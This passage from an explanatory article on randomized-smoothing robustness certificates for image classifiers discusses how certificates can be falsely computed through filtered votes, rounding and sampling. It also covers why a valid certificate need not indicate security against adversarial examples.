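The figures are much lower for L-infinity attacks. With the best result at an L2 radius of 1.5, a defender can certify only about a third of ImageNet images against a change of one brightness step in every pixel. A CIFAR-10 certificate against changes of 8/255 needs an L2 radius of 1.74, and dual smoothing certified 8.8% of images at 1.75. The best students in Lee and Chung's experiments kept about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same L-infinity size. The students' true robustness may be lower than 50% and the smoothed network's may be higher than 8.8%, but the comparison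 shows how much accuracy a defender currently gives up for a proof by this route.

Certificates are also still slow to compute. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image using 10,000 noisy copies on one graphics card took 14 seconds with ordinary smoothing, 20 on average with Multiscale and 23 with dual smoothing.

### False certificates in practice

A certificate can be false even if its theorem is correct, because the program may not do exactly what the theorem assumes. For example, a system might discard some of the noisy copies, such as those on which the network is not confident, and count votes only among the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that Cohen's formula is not valid for these votes. If the system discards 90% of the copies and labels 90% of the rest "car", only 9% of all copies are both kept and labelled "car".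 The formula limits how fast this 9% can change, but not how fast the share of kept copies labelled "car" can change, because the number kept also depends on the image.

Cohen's formula can give too large a radius when a system discards some noisy values. Consider a system with one feature and σ = 1 that keeps a noisy value only if it is below −1 or above 1, and labels it by its sign. At an input of −0.1, 18.4% of noisy values fall below −1 and 13.6% above 1, so 57.6% of the values kept are labelled negative. For this share, the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at zero, only 0.1 away.

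Calculating the radius from the shares of all noisy copies, including the discarded ones, fixes the problem. In the example, these shares are 18.4% and 13.6%, which give a radius of exactly 0.1. The predictions stay the same and the network needs no extra runs. The original calculation is also safe if the kept region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two kept points stays inside it.

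Khilji and colleagues found the error in AuditVotes, a released defence that keeps only noisy copies with a top probability above 0.9. Its calculation appeared to certify 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, but the corrected calculation certified 32.0%. They attacked 128 images and confirmed that the label changed inside the claimed radius for 12. Ordinary smoothing without a filter certified 39.2%, so in this case the filter made the certificates worse as well as harder to calculate.

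Rounding can also invalidate a certificate. The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer could produce noise only in multiples of 0.01. A pixel of brightness 0.500 would always give noisy values with a third decimal of 0, and a pixel of 0.503 would always give values with a third decimal of 3. A classifier that used only this digit could label every noisy copy of an image "car" if the pixel was 0.500 and "truck" if it was 0.503. The defender would certify the "car" image at a large radius, although adding 0.003 to the pixel would change the label to "truck".

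Real computers round much more finely, and an ordinary network is unlikely to depend on the last digit, but rounding still breaks the theorem's claim to hold for every classifier. In 2023, Václav Voráček and Matthias Hein proposed a version of smoothing that remains sound in floating-point arithmetic, the standard way computers store decimal numbers.

Rounding does not invalidate the certificate if the images and the noise use the same grid of values, such as the 256 brightness levels of an image file. If x is on the grid, adding noise to x and then rounding gives the same result as rounding the noise first and then adding it to x. The computer can add the rounded noise exactly, and rounding after adding Gaussian noise is just post-processing, so Cohen's proof still applies to every image on the grid.

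The system must also estimate the label of the altered image from a limited number of noisy copies. Suppose 99% of an image's noisy copies are labelled "car" at σ = 0.5, which gives a radius of 1.16. After an attack of size 1.1, that share could fall to 55%. A majority vote over 100 copies would then give a wrong label about 13% of the time. The certificate would still be valid, because "car" would still be the most probable label.

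Repeated queries, which Lecuyer and colleagues warned about, make this worse. In this example, ten attempts with the same altered image would produce at least one wrong label about three-quarters of the time. Cohen and colleagues' rule of declining to answer when the lead is unclear prevents most of these errors, but it lets the attacker cause refusals instead. Lecuyer and colleagues were also concerned about an attacker who controls the source of randomness. That attacker faces an ordinary deterministic network and can use a gradient attack to search for an input that fools it with the chosen noise.

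Sun and colleagues formalized their theorems and proofs in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. This protects against mistakes in the mathematics, but it cannot show that the noise generator or the network runs as the theorems assume.

### Certificates for wrong labels

An adversarial example can itself have a valid certificate. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a car by an L2 distance of 1.5, so that the network labels it "truck", and the defender certifies the altered image at a radius of 0.4. Every image within 0.4 of the altered one gets the label "truck", so the certificate is correct, but it does not cover the original photograph, which is 1.5 away.

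Such large perturbations do not always look suspicious. Brightening every pixel of an ImageNet photograph by 0.05 has an L2 size of 19, many times larger than typical certificates, but a person would see only a slightly lighter picture. In 2020, Amin Ghiasi and colleagues produced misclassified images with strong certificates by making smooth changes that were large in norm but looked natural. Rotating or shifting an image can also produce a large L2 change, which ordinary norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover.

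Cullen and colleagues argue from cases like these that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label. Clean and attacked images can both have certificates, so a certificate alone does not show whether an attack has taken place. The researchers worry that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other protections, a result they call "security theater".

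They also argue that certificates can help attackers by showing where no adversarial example exists, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This would help against an attacker who can only submit queries, but a white-box attacker could still calculate the certificates by running the network on noisy copies of an input.

A certificate can be useful even if it cannot detect attacks. Suppose the attacker can change an image by an L2 distance of at most 0.3, and the image that the system receives has a certified radius of 0.5. The original image lies within 0.3 of the received one and therefore gets the same label. If that label is wrong, it would have been wrong without the attack. The defender only needs to know a limit on the size of the change, not the true label or whether anyone tampered with the image.

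Certified accuracy is also useful before deployment, when a developer tests the network on images with known labels. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label stays the same if the attacker keeps within the certified norm and radius. They also agree that even a partial improvement in security has value, but think that the false confidence it creates may outweigh the benefit.

Whether a limit on the perturbation's norm is realistic depends largely on the application. The limit is plausible if the attacker must hide small changes in a digital file that someone will compare with the original. It is much less plausible for a road sign, where an attacker can use a large sticker and nobody has an original image to compare it with.

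The size of a radius is also hard to interpret without knowing the data. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 might enclose every image in one data set and only a single image in another. If the certified radius around a photo of a car also encloses a photo of a truck, the classifier must give both the same label, so it gets at least one wrong. They recommend that researchers report how far apart typical inputs are, test on data closer to real applications, and compare methods on shared code and hardware. An annual competition already makes such comparisons for some certificates that do not use random noise.
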